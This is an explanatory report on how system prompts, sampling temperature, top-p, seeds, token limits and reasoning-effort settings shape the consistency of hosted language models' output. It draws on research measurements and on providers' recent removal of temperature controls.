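# How consistently system prompts, temperature and token limits control hosted language models

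## What can an operator set, and what counts as consistent output?

A hosted language model runs on a company's servers, and people reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The company that serves the model is the provider; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The operator is the company or developer that builds a product on the model, such as an online shop's help desk, and the user is the person who types into that product. Operators steer the model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions they place before the conversation, and with a few settings they send with each request. They seldom retrain the model.

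Operators want different things from these settings. A shop wants every customer to hear the same return policy. A programmer whose software reads the model's replies wants them in one fixed format, and a researcher wants to repeat an experiment and get the same result. Some settings can guarantee a result because the provider's software enforces them, while others only make it more likely. The difference comes from how a model produces text, one small piece at a time.

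### One request from start to finish

When a customer asks a kitchen shop's help desk whether an opened kettle can be returned, the shop's software sends the provider a list of messages: the system prompt with the return rules, the conversation so far, and the new question. Anthropic's *Messages examples* describes a stateless interface, which means that the operator sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI can also store the conversation itself, but an operator who links a request to the previous response still has to resend the system prompt. According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API, the earlier instructions do not carry over.

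The provider's software uses a template to turn the list into one long sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The template adds control tokens that mark where each message begins and who wrote it. In Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, two models tuned from the same base model use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Most templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may go on writing the customer's question, since it only continues a sequence.

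OpenAI publishes the complete format for gpt-oss, a series of models whose weights anyone can download. Its sample sequence begins with a message that gives the model's identity, the current date and the line "Reasoning: high". The operator's instructions come next (in the sample, to always answer in riddles), along with a list of tools the model can call. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows, and the opening of the reply comes last. Reasoning effort is a setting to the operator, but it reaches this model as a line of text. OpenAI designed the format to resemble its hosted interface, though its hosted models may handle the setting differently.

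The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Software divides the logits by the temperature, converts them into probabilities, and picks one token, either by a weighted random draw or by taking the most likely. The new token is added to the sequence and the process repeats. Since each pick becomes part of the input for the next, one different token early in a reply can lead to a different paragraph. Reasoning models use the same loop to write intermediate reasoning before the visible answer.

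The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-turn token or a stop sequence the operator chose, or when the reply reaches the token limit. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes that limit as an absolute maximum, which the model may never reach. The reply includes a stop reason, so the shop can tell whether an answer was finished or cut off.

### What the operator controls

The table lists the main settings, with the names that OpenAI gives them.

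| Setting | Field in OpenAI's interface | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | `instructions` | Puts the operator's text into the model's input |
| Sampling settings | `temperature` (0 to 2), `top_p` | Change how software picks the next token |
| Seed | none | Fixes the sequence of random draws, where a provider offers it |
| Token limit | `max_output_tokens` | Stops generation at a maximum that counts reasoning as well as visible text |
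| Output schema | `text.format` | Holds the reply to a data structure that the operator supplies |
| Reasoning effort | `reasoning.effort` | Tells the model how much to think, from `none` to `max` |
| Model version | `model` | Selects the model by a general name or a dated one |

Anthropic offers a similar set of settings, adds top-k (another sampling setting) and also has no seed. A particular model may not accept every documented setting. OpenAI warns that some reasoning models support only some effort values, and by late 2026 the leading hosted models reject or ignore temperature in most uses. The model name can also determine whether the operator gets a fixed version. OpenAI lists both `gpt-5.5` and `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and the dated name requests a snapshot, or fixed version, of the model. For `gpt-6-astra` it lists only the undated name.

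The operator doesn't control much else about a request, including part of its text. In the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves the right to insert its own messages into the input and acknowledges that developers may not know these messages exist. OpenAI calls its insertions "system" messages and the operator's instructions "developer" messages, but most of the industry, and much of OpenAI's own interface, uses "system" for what the operator writes. OpenAI trains its models to rank its own messages above the operator's, and the operator's above the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard limits that rank above all these messages and that neither operators nor users can override. The company revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern other matters, such as conversations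 with teenagers and false premises in questions.

The operator also cannot control the hardware that runs a request, the server's load at the time, or any filters the provider applies to questions and answers. It can request a faster or cheaper class of service, but OpenAI notes that the response may report a different class. Not knowing how a service works also limits research. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, chose open models that they could run themselves because commercial services may contain undisclosed caches and retrieval systems that would distort a test of consistency. A cache, for example, could make a model look perfectly repeatable by returning the same stored reply twice.

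People who use a chat app control less than API customers do. An API customer can write the entire conversation, including assistant messages that no model produced, while an app user types messages and perhaps picks a model from a menu. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and sometimes the operator, and the user may see none of the instructions that precede the conversation. OpenAI says very long ChatGPT conversations lose some of their earlier text before they reach the model, possibly without the user's knowledge. Two people who type the same question into the same app may therefore send the model quite different input.

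### Same text, same answer, same behaviour

"Consistent" can mean that a repeated request returns identical text, or that it returns the same answer even if the wording differs. It can also mean that the product behaves similarly over many cases, applying the rules, keeping the tone and refusing what it should about as often from one week to the next.

Suppose the kitchen shop accepts returns of unopened goods within 30 days. A tester asks about the opened kettle ten times. One reply opens with an apology, another quotes the rule, and a third suggests the repair service. No two replies are identical, but all ten decline the return. Over the next month, the help desk handles several thousand return requests, granting those the policy allows and declining the rest. No customer is worse off because the wording varies, even though the product would completely fail a test that required identical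 text.

Identical text still matters where software reads the reply. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, point out that a human reader gets the same answer from two phrasings, while a program that extracts the answer may fail if the format changes. Variation in the text also makes it hard for a developer to test such software by comparing its output with a stored copy.

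A model's overall score can stay steady even when its individual answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. At temperature 1.0, the small model Llama-3-8B scored 42.8% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points between runs. But it gave the same choice at least nine times out of ten on only 11% of the questions. It made about the same number of errors in each run, but on different questions. The effect was much weaker in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, answered 94% of the questions consistently at the same temperature.

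A monthly error rate doesn't show whether a system answers the same question differently from one time to the next, and that inconsistency may be what matters to a customer. A help desk that wrongly refuses 5% of valid returns, but a different 5% each month, has a stable error rate and still treats customers unfairly. Pinhanez and colleagues observe that in many countries a company that answers identical questions differently may be committing deception or discrimination.

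Consistency needs a finer division for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps and call tools such as a booking system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency of outcome (the task succeeds every time or fails every time) from consistency of the path taken and of the resources used. An agent that cancels the right order by a different route each time satisfies the customer but is hard to audit. If its cost varies threefold between runs, it is also hard to budget for.

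Consistent output can still be wrong, so repeating a question tests a model's stability but not its accuracy. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.3 answered 74% of the questions consistently, but its consistent answer was wrong for 33% of all questions.

### The measures

Text agreement is the share of repeated runs that return exactly the same text, and answer agreement is the share that reach the same final answer. Atil and colleagues use a strict form of both, called TARr@N for raw text and TARa@N for answers. They run each test question N times and count it only if all N results match. An extra run can lower the score but never raise it, so a score for ten runs is not comparable with one for five.

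A model's answers can be far more consistent than its wording. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, ten times at temperature zero on a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names. It chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but there was no question for which it produced the same text every time.

Answer agreement depends on what counts as the same answer. Atil and colleagues extracted the chosen option with hand-written rules, which they caution may not carry over exactly if the experiment is repeated. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) used a second language model as judge. Character-by-character comparison found differences in about 1% to 7% of cases, depending on the workload, while the judge treated the outputs as equivalent more than 99% of the time. The judge's figure depends on its accuracy,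 and it might miss a changed date or a missing "not".

In the multiple-choice study, Pinhanez and colleagues call a question consistently answered if at least nine of ten runs agree. They chose this threshold by considering how accurate a guesser would need to be to pass. A threshold of six would require 93% accuracy, which they thought too lax, and a threshold of ten would require more than 99.99%, which they thought excessive. A threshold of nine requires 99%.

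The fraction of distinct outputs is the number of different texts divided by the number of runs. Ten runs that yield three different texts score 0.3, and ten identical texts score 0.1, the lowest possible score for ten runs. The measure is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it ignores how often each text appears. Nine identical replies and one different reply score 0.2, and so does an even split between two replies.

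For tasks that either succeed or fail, the usual measure is success on all of k tries, written pass^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer service in a shop and at an airline. The wording of the conversation can vary, and only the final state of the database and certain required information in the agent's messages are checked. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves the most money. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return and the agent's messages contain the two correct amounts. The check is objective but, as Yao and colleagues concede, incomplete, because an agent that processed the return without asking for confirmation would break the shop's policy and still pass.

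If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. With six successes in eight runs, the estimates are 15/28, or 54%, for pass^2 and 96% for pass@2. Pass@k is useful to programmers who can test several attempts and keep the best, but less so for a customer who gets only one attempt.

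GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single tries in the shop, but it succeeded on all eight tries for only about 25% of the tasks. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic or unsuccessful on others, a difference that is useful for an operator to know but that the average hides. Scores have risen since 2024, but the gap between the two measures persists in newer models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in all three attempts on 31% of one group of 48 tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54%. On a second group, of 18 tasks, both figures were zero.

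Rabanser and colleagues' measure counts such uniform failure as consistent. For a task with success rate p, they compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten. The average over tasks measures consistency separately from skill, whereas pass^k combines the two.

There is no single accepted number for measuring behaviour over many cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats several measures as fairly standard, including success across runs, consistency across equivalent inputs and the rate of compliance with rules. It keeps them separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing starts. Rabanser and colleagues combine several measures into an overall score but leave out breaches of safety rules. If these were averaged in, an agent that behaves well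 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still score very highly.

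## How do temperature, top-p and seeds affect the text?

Temperature, top-p and the seed change how software picks each token from the model's scores, but they don't change the model itself. Recent experiments with temperature mostly use open models or older hosted ones, because most leading hosted models now reject or ignore the setting.

### From scores to probabilities

If a token has the logit z_i, its probability at temperature T is

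p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the kitchen shop's help desk is starting a reply, and the only possible first tokens are "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Thanks", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
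| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a given temperature, token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logit of "Sorry" is one point higher than that of "Unfortunately", so "Sorry" is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 148 times as likely at 0.2. The tokens rank in the same order of probability at every temperature, so lowering it can only increase the ratio by which a likelier token already leads.

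At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so software treats a setting of zero as greedy decoding and takes the token with the highest logit at each step. The resulting reply isn't always the most probable one overall. If the top first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.30. Another pair, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, reaches 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it has already chosen the other first token.

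### Truncation and penalties

Many tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense at a given point in the text, but each has a small chance of being drawn. Truncation removes the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach p. A newer method, min-p, keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely token. Software then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 again.

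In the example at temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes "Thanks" and leaves the other two tokens at 73% and 27%. A top-p of 0.9 has the same effect, because the first two tokens add up to 0.91. A top-p of 0.5 leaves only "Sorry", which amounts to greedy decoding. A top-k of 40 keeps 40 tokens even when one of them has nearly all the probability, while top-p may keep a single token at one step and hundreds at another, depending on how the probability is spread.

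The effect of top-p also depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. At temperature 2, the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of only 0.81, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three tokens if applied after temperature but still removes "Thanks" if applied before. La Rosa (2026) tested both orders on seven open models in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* and found that accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. In *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older Chat Completions interface, OpenAI recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both.

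Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. OpenAI's frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has occurred, while its presence penalty depends only on whether the token has occurred at all. A presence penalty of 1.5 would cut the logit of "Sorry" from 2 to 0.5 after its first use and make "Unfortunately" the most likely token. Penalties can therefore change the ranking of tokens, which temperature cannot do, and they alter the text even under greedy decoding. They also penalise words that a reply needs to repeat, such as a product name. Logit bias lets a developer add a number between -100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. Values near -100 ban the token, and values near 100 force it.

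### Small chances over a long reply

Small chances of sampling a different token add up over the hundreds of tokens in a reply. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.995 at every step, a sampled 500-token reply has about an 8% chance (0.995^500) of matching the greedy reply, which always uses the most likely token. For a 100-token reply, the chance is about 61%.

In real text, models are more uncertain about some tokens than others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured how uncertain models were about each token of their written reasoning. Most tokens were close to certain, including word endings and fragments of code, while a minority were "forking tokens" at which the reasoning could take different directions.

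This unevenness limits what a low temperature can achieve. In the even case, if each step has just one alternative token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a complete match from 8% to about 99%. Suppose instead that a reply has 495 certain tokens and five steps where two tokens are split 60 to 40. The chance of a complete match is again about 8% at temperature 1, but it rises to only 16% at 0.5 and 54% at 0.2. A low temperature almost eliminates very unlikely tokens, but close choices still vary until the temperature is very near zero.

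A fork between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" alters only the tone of a refusal, while one between "can" and "cannot" alters the decision.

### What a seed fixes

To sample a token, software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Sorry", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Unfortunately", and anything higher gives "Thanks". The numbers look random but come from a formula, and the seed is its starting point. The same seed produces the same numbers in the same order, so if the probabilities are also the same, the text will be identical even at a high temperature.

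A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the boundary between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" is at 0.665, a draw of 0.660 gives "Sorry". If the boundary moves to 0.655, the same draw gives "Unfortunately", and the model continues a different text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the intentional randomness of sampling from unintentional variation in the logits, which other requests on the same server can cause. When they repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around an average. A seed removes only the intentional randomness, and it has no effect under greedy decoding, which uses no random draw.

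OpenAI introduced a seed for developers in November 2023 and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) told developers to keep the seed and every other setting the same and to check the system fingerprint. This code, returned with each response, identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. OpenAI expected infrastructure updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year. Even if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, there was still "a small chance" of a different response.

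In a demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but there were four different texts among them. They were still much more alike than five responses generated without a seed, which OpenAI attributed to the seed. However, the responses without a seed used a temperature of 0.7, and lowering it to zero would have made the texts more alike even without a seed.

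Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, ran a cleaner comparison in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* by keeping the temperature at 0.7. Without a seed, GPT-4o wrote three different openings to a story about the origin of the universe. With a seed of 42, two of the three openings were identical and the third diverged after two sentences. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern fits Microsoft's warning that longer responses are generally less deterministic. Microsoft also promises less consistency than OpenAI does, saying that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

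*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a seed does not make results fully reproducible and that the fingerprint changes frequently. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) found that its model provider was not deterministic even though every request included a seed, so the study repeated each experiment with ten seeds and reported the spread.

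Repeating a test with several seeds is good practice even where a seed works perfectly, because one seed gives only one draw, which may be lucky. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran models on benchmarks under 16 fixed seeds and found that scores varied by significantly more than the paper's baseline fluctuation. A developer who publishes the score from only one seed could, knowingly or not, be publishing the best one.

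OpenAI now marks both the seed and the system fingerprint as deprecated in Chat Completions. Its newer Responses API, which it recommends for new projects, has neither. On the company's developer forum, a contributor to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* suggests setting top-p to 0.000001 instead, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This imitates greedy decoding where a model accepts the setting, but it cannot reproduce a randomly sampled answer, as a seed was meant to. Without the fingerprint, operators also lose a way to tell whether a changed answer coincided with a change in OpenAI's systems.

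### Accuracy

Developer guides have long recommended a low temperature for factual work. In an early systematic test, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) asked nine models of the time each multiple-choice question ten times. Accuracy did not change significantly for any of them between temperatures of 0 and 1. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at around 1.6.

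Newer models show much the same pattern up to temperature 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, using four recent open models, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, with all other settings fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested answers drawn from long documents. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A model's results rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart at one document length.

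Temperature affects small models less uniformly. La Rosa tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% with greedy decoding, 48% at temperature 0.7 and 40% at 1.0. Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 61% to 64% and then 67% across the same settings. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the results don't support a rule that a temperature of zero is always best.

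At temperature 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points compared with 0.7, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they stopped giving answers, not because they gave more wrong ones. One reply from Llama-3.1-8B began with the steps of an accounting method and ended in a string of unrelated words, and the share of that model's replies that hit the token limit rose from 11% to 86%. Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy in the fragile models that La Rosa tested with it, but it brought no improvement at 0.7 or 1.0 in the six stable models tested. An operator who stays between 0.7 and 1.0 may therefore gain nothing from adjusting top-p on such tasks. These tests were run with reasoning off. In a small check with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points between 0.7 and 1.3, compared with about 3 without it.

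### Why a repeatable answer can be wrong

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give the answer it already favours, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, a model might answer two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, both a single token long. At temperature 1, it gives the right answer to the first question a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer to the second the same probability. At temperature 0.2, both probabilities rise to 0.88, and at zero the model always gets the first question right and the second wrong. Its average score is 50% at every temperature.

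Renze and Guven found that at temperature zero, the model tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. At higher temperatures, its results on individual questions were more mixed, but the average over all questions hardly changed.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured both accuracy and consistency on a larger scale. They asked an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model 296 questions about world events, ten times at each of ten temperatures. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6. The share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% at temperature 0.2, the lowest setting, to 30% at 2.0. Since only about 37% of forecasts were correct at 0.2, at least 29% gave the most common answer and were wrong.

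Higher temperatures also reduced repeatability in other models and tasks, though by varying amounts. The nine small models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested answered an average of 69% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) used hosted models to classify texts. Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.973 at temperature zero to 0.828 at 1.5 in one study, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. GPT-4.1's accuracy score stayed between 0.636 and 0.657 over the same temperature range.

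The two-question example is simplified, because temperature acts on each token in turn when an answer takes many tokens. The greedy answer may therefore differ from the answer that sampling gives most often, and changing the temperature can help or hurt on a particular question. Some errors persist when the temperature changes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all make the same mistake.

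### Variety

Operators often raise the temperature when they want more varied text. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues had Llama 2-Chat write stories at seven temperatures between almost zero and 2, and asked 36 people to rate them. Higher temperatures made the stories slightly more novel and slightly less coherent. Across the whole range, novelty rose by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The experiment used one model and one prompt, "Write a story."

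Later work with GPT-4o also found modest gains. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) collected ideas for new products and measured how far apart they were in meaning. Diversity rose from 0.618 at temperature zero to 0.679 at 1, and above 1 the output often became nonsensical. Pooling ideas from several models increased diversity much more, bringing it close to that of human ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At 2.0 the text was too garbled to classify. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible link between temperature and convergent creativity, meaning how well an idea fits the task rather than how unusual it is.

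Temperature has little effect on the text because training has already concentrated the probabilities on a few kinds of reply. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that changing a base model's settings from a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7 to a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 reduced the diversity of its output by 11%, while further training on examples of reasoning reduced it by 62%. The 11% figure may understate the effect of temperature, since the higher top-p would have increased diversity, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

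Variety is most useful when something can pick out the best attempt, such as a test suite that checks ten versions of a program. The best temperature then depends on the number of attempts. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculated the best mix of temperatures for pass@k, where one success in k attempts is enough. The mix usually performed only slightly better than a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

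### Repetition

Very low temperatures can trap a model in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

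Pipis and colleagues trace some of these loops to what the small model failed to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The small model learns that a new step is due but not which of five candidates is correct, so it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely choice. Greedy decoding picks it, returns to much the same point and picks it again, and each repetition makes the next one more probable.

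A higher temperature lets the model break out of a loop, and most providers of open reasoning models recommend one for this reason. But the model still hasn't learned which step is correct. At high temperatures, the small models in the experiment rarely looped, but they still wrote much longer responses than the model they had learned from.

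## Which sampling settings do current hosted models accept?

As of December 2026, leading hosted models usually either return an error when sent a temperature of 0.2 or reply normally without applying it. Anthropic and Google have removed temperature, top-p and top-k from their recent models. OpenAI allows temperature and top-p only when the model answers without reasoning first.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Replacement control |
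|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Error, except at or very near the default | Effort (default `high`) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error, except at or very near the default | Effort (default `medium`) |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Reasoning effort, from `low` up |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only at reasoning effort `none` | Reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Thinking level (default `medium`) |
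| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google tells developers to remove them | Thinking level, `low` to `high` (default `medium`) |

### The rules at each provider

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic returns a 400 error (invalid request) if an operator sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. According to *Class*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 or more still pass so that older software keeps working, but any top-k value fails. The restriction also applies to Anthropic's newest models, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work, can return the error too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

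Some older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still accept other values, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that their text may not reliably carry a watermark if the operator changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes replacing the random number used in sampling with one derived from a secret key and the preceding few words, which leaves a pattern detectable with the key. Anthropic doesn't give the watermark as a reason for removing the settings, and it removed them before it introduced the watermark.

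OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers should remove temperature and top-p from a request unless its reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra does, but it defaults to `medium`, so an operator who wants a temperature of 0.2 must turn reasoning off. Requests with reasoning must also leave out the options that return token probabilities, so the operator can't see how likely the alternative tokens were. The guide covers models only up to GPT-6.1, but if GPT-6.2 follows the same rule, temperature will work there only with reasoning off, if at all.

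Google began ignoring temperature, top-p and top-k with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, and says that future generations will return an error if these are set. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, and says that frequency and presence penalties already cause an error. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove the sampling settings. Google announced the change for all later Gemini models, so Gemini 4 should either ignore the settings or reject them.

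Two Chinese companies restricted the settings on earlier reasoning models. In 2025, DeepSeek's hosted interface accepted temperature and top-p for its R1 model but ignored both. In early 2026, Moonshot fixed the temperature of its hosted Kimi K2.5 and returned an error for other values. Both companies also publish model weights, and an operator who runs a downloaded model can choose any temperature because they control the sampling software. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* shows developers where to put sampling settings for Ollama, a program for running open models locally.

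### An error or no effect

An error is inconvenient, but it immediately alerts the operator that something has changed. After Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature when it reached the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, and the requests failed. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user reported the failure and Cursor's staff acknowledged the bug. In the same month, Microsoft's Azure service began rejecting a top-p of 0, which imitates greedy decoding.

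An ignored setting gives no such warning. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out in a post on Google's change that a request can remain valid while the application loses an expected control. The number is still in the operator's code, so anyone who reads it will assume that the setting works.

Operators can lose a setting this way without changing anything. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user noted that the API still allowed changes to temperature and top-p on Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Google's web tool no longer did. On October 8, 2026, Google (2026) deprecated that model and announced that it was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores both settings. If the kitchen shop's help desk had been using Gemini 3.5 Flash at a temperature of 0.2, it would have moved to 1.0 without an error.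 In the earlier three-word example, the share of refusals opening with "Sorry" would have fallen from 99% to 67%.

Companies between the operator and the provider can also ignore a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores temperature for Opus 4.7, so a request that Anthropic would have rejected succeeds. APIYI, a reseller, found that GPT-6 Astra rejected temperature on its official routes, while another route accepted the setting and ignored it. These are one reseller's tests, but they show why an operator needs to check the route as well as the model.

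Research records can be inaccurate in the same way. *Fix Anthropic temperature for newer Claude models*, a change that johnjosephhorton proposed to the software package EDSL, would send newer Claude models a temperature of 1.0 while keeping the user's own value in the saved parameters. This would prevent the error, but a study could then record a temperature of 0.2 for text sampled at 1.0.

Operators can check whether a model ignores the temperature setting by requesting the opening line of a story twenty times at temperature zero and twenty times with no temperature set. If the two batches vary about equally, the setting probably has no effect. A factual question is a poor test because the model might give the same answer at either temperature.

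### Reasons and objections

Google discouraged low temperatures before it removed the setting. Google Cloud's prompting guide for Gemini 3 recommends keeping the default of 1.0. It says the model's reasoning is optimised for that value and warns that lower values may cause looping or other unexpected behaviour. Google's migration guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash gives no reason for the removal and no measurements.

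Independent research supports part of this warning. Pipis and colleagues saw loops under greedy decoding, but far more often in a small model than in the larger model it had learned from. This is a reason to avoid temperature zero on small reasoning models, but it is weak evidence about whether a large hosted model would perform worse at 0.7. Other tests of open models found almost no difference in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. Google may have seen larger effects in its own models, which are trained differently.

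Anthropic tells developers who used temperature zero for determinism that it never guaranteed identical outputs. This is true, but many operators only wanted less variation. The small models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested were about twice as consistent at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1.0. Operators who can no longer lower the temperature may lose an imperfect way to make answers more repeatable.

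Developers have mostly argued from their own experience. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer objected to the lack of a transition period and asked for another way to get "deterministic-ish" output. In the opening post of *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user complained that at a temperature of 1.0 the model makes many unrequested changes to code, creating bugs and removing logs. Another Gemini user argued that long conversations need a lower temperature and top-p.

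These reports show that developers used the temperature setting, but not that it caused the problems. A model that assigns a high probability to an unwanted edit will make it at a low temperature too, and more regularly. Testing whether temperature was the cause would require running the same coding tasks at several temperatures on a model that still accepts the setting, and counting the unrequested changes.

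### Effort as a replacement

Providers now offer a setting for how much the model reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic call it effort, and Google calls it the thinking level. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's version as a control on the maximum depth of the model's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, operators can lower the effort but can't turn reasoning off.

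Unlike temperature, effort changes how much the model writes before it answers. Anthropic describes effort as a trade-off between intelligence and the number of tokens used, and Google describes the thinking level as a trade-off between intelligence and speed. Neither company promises more repeatable answers in these descriptions.

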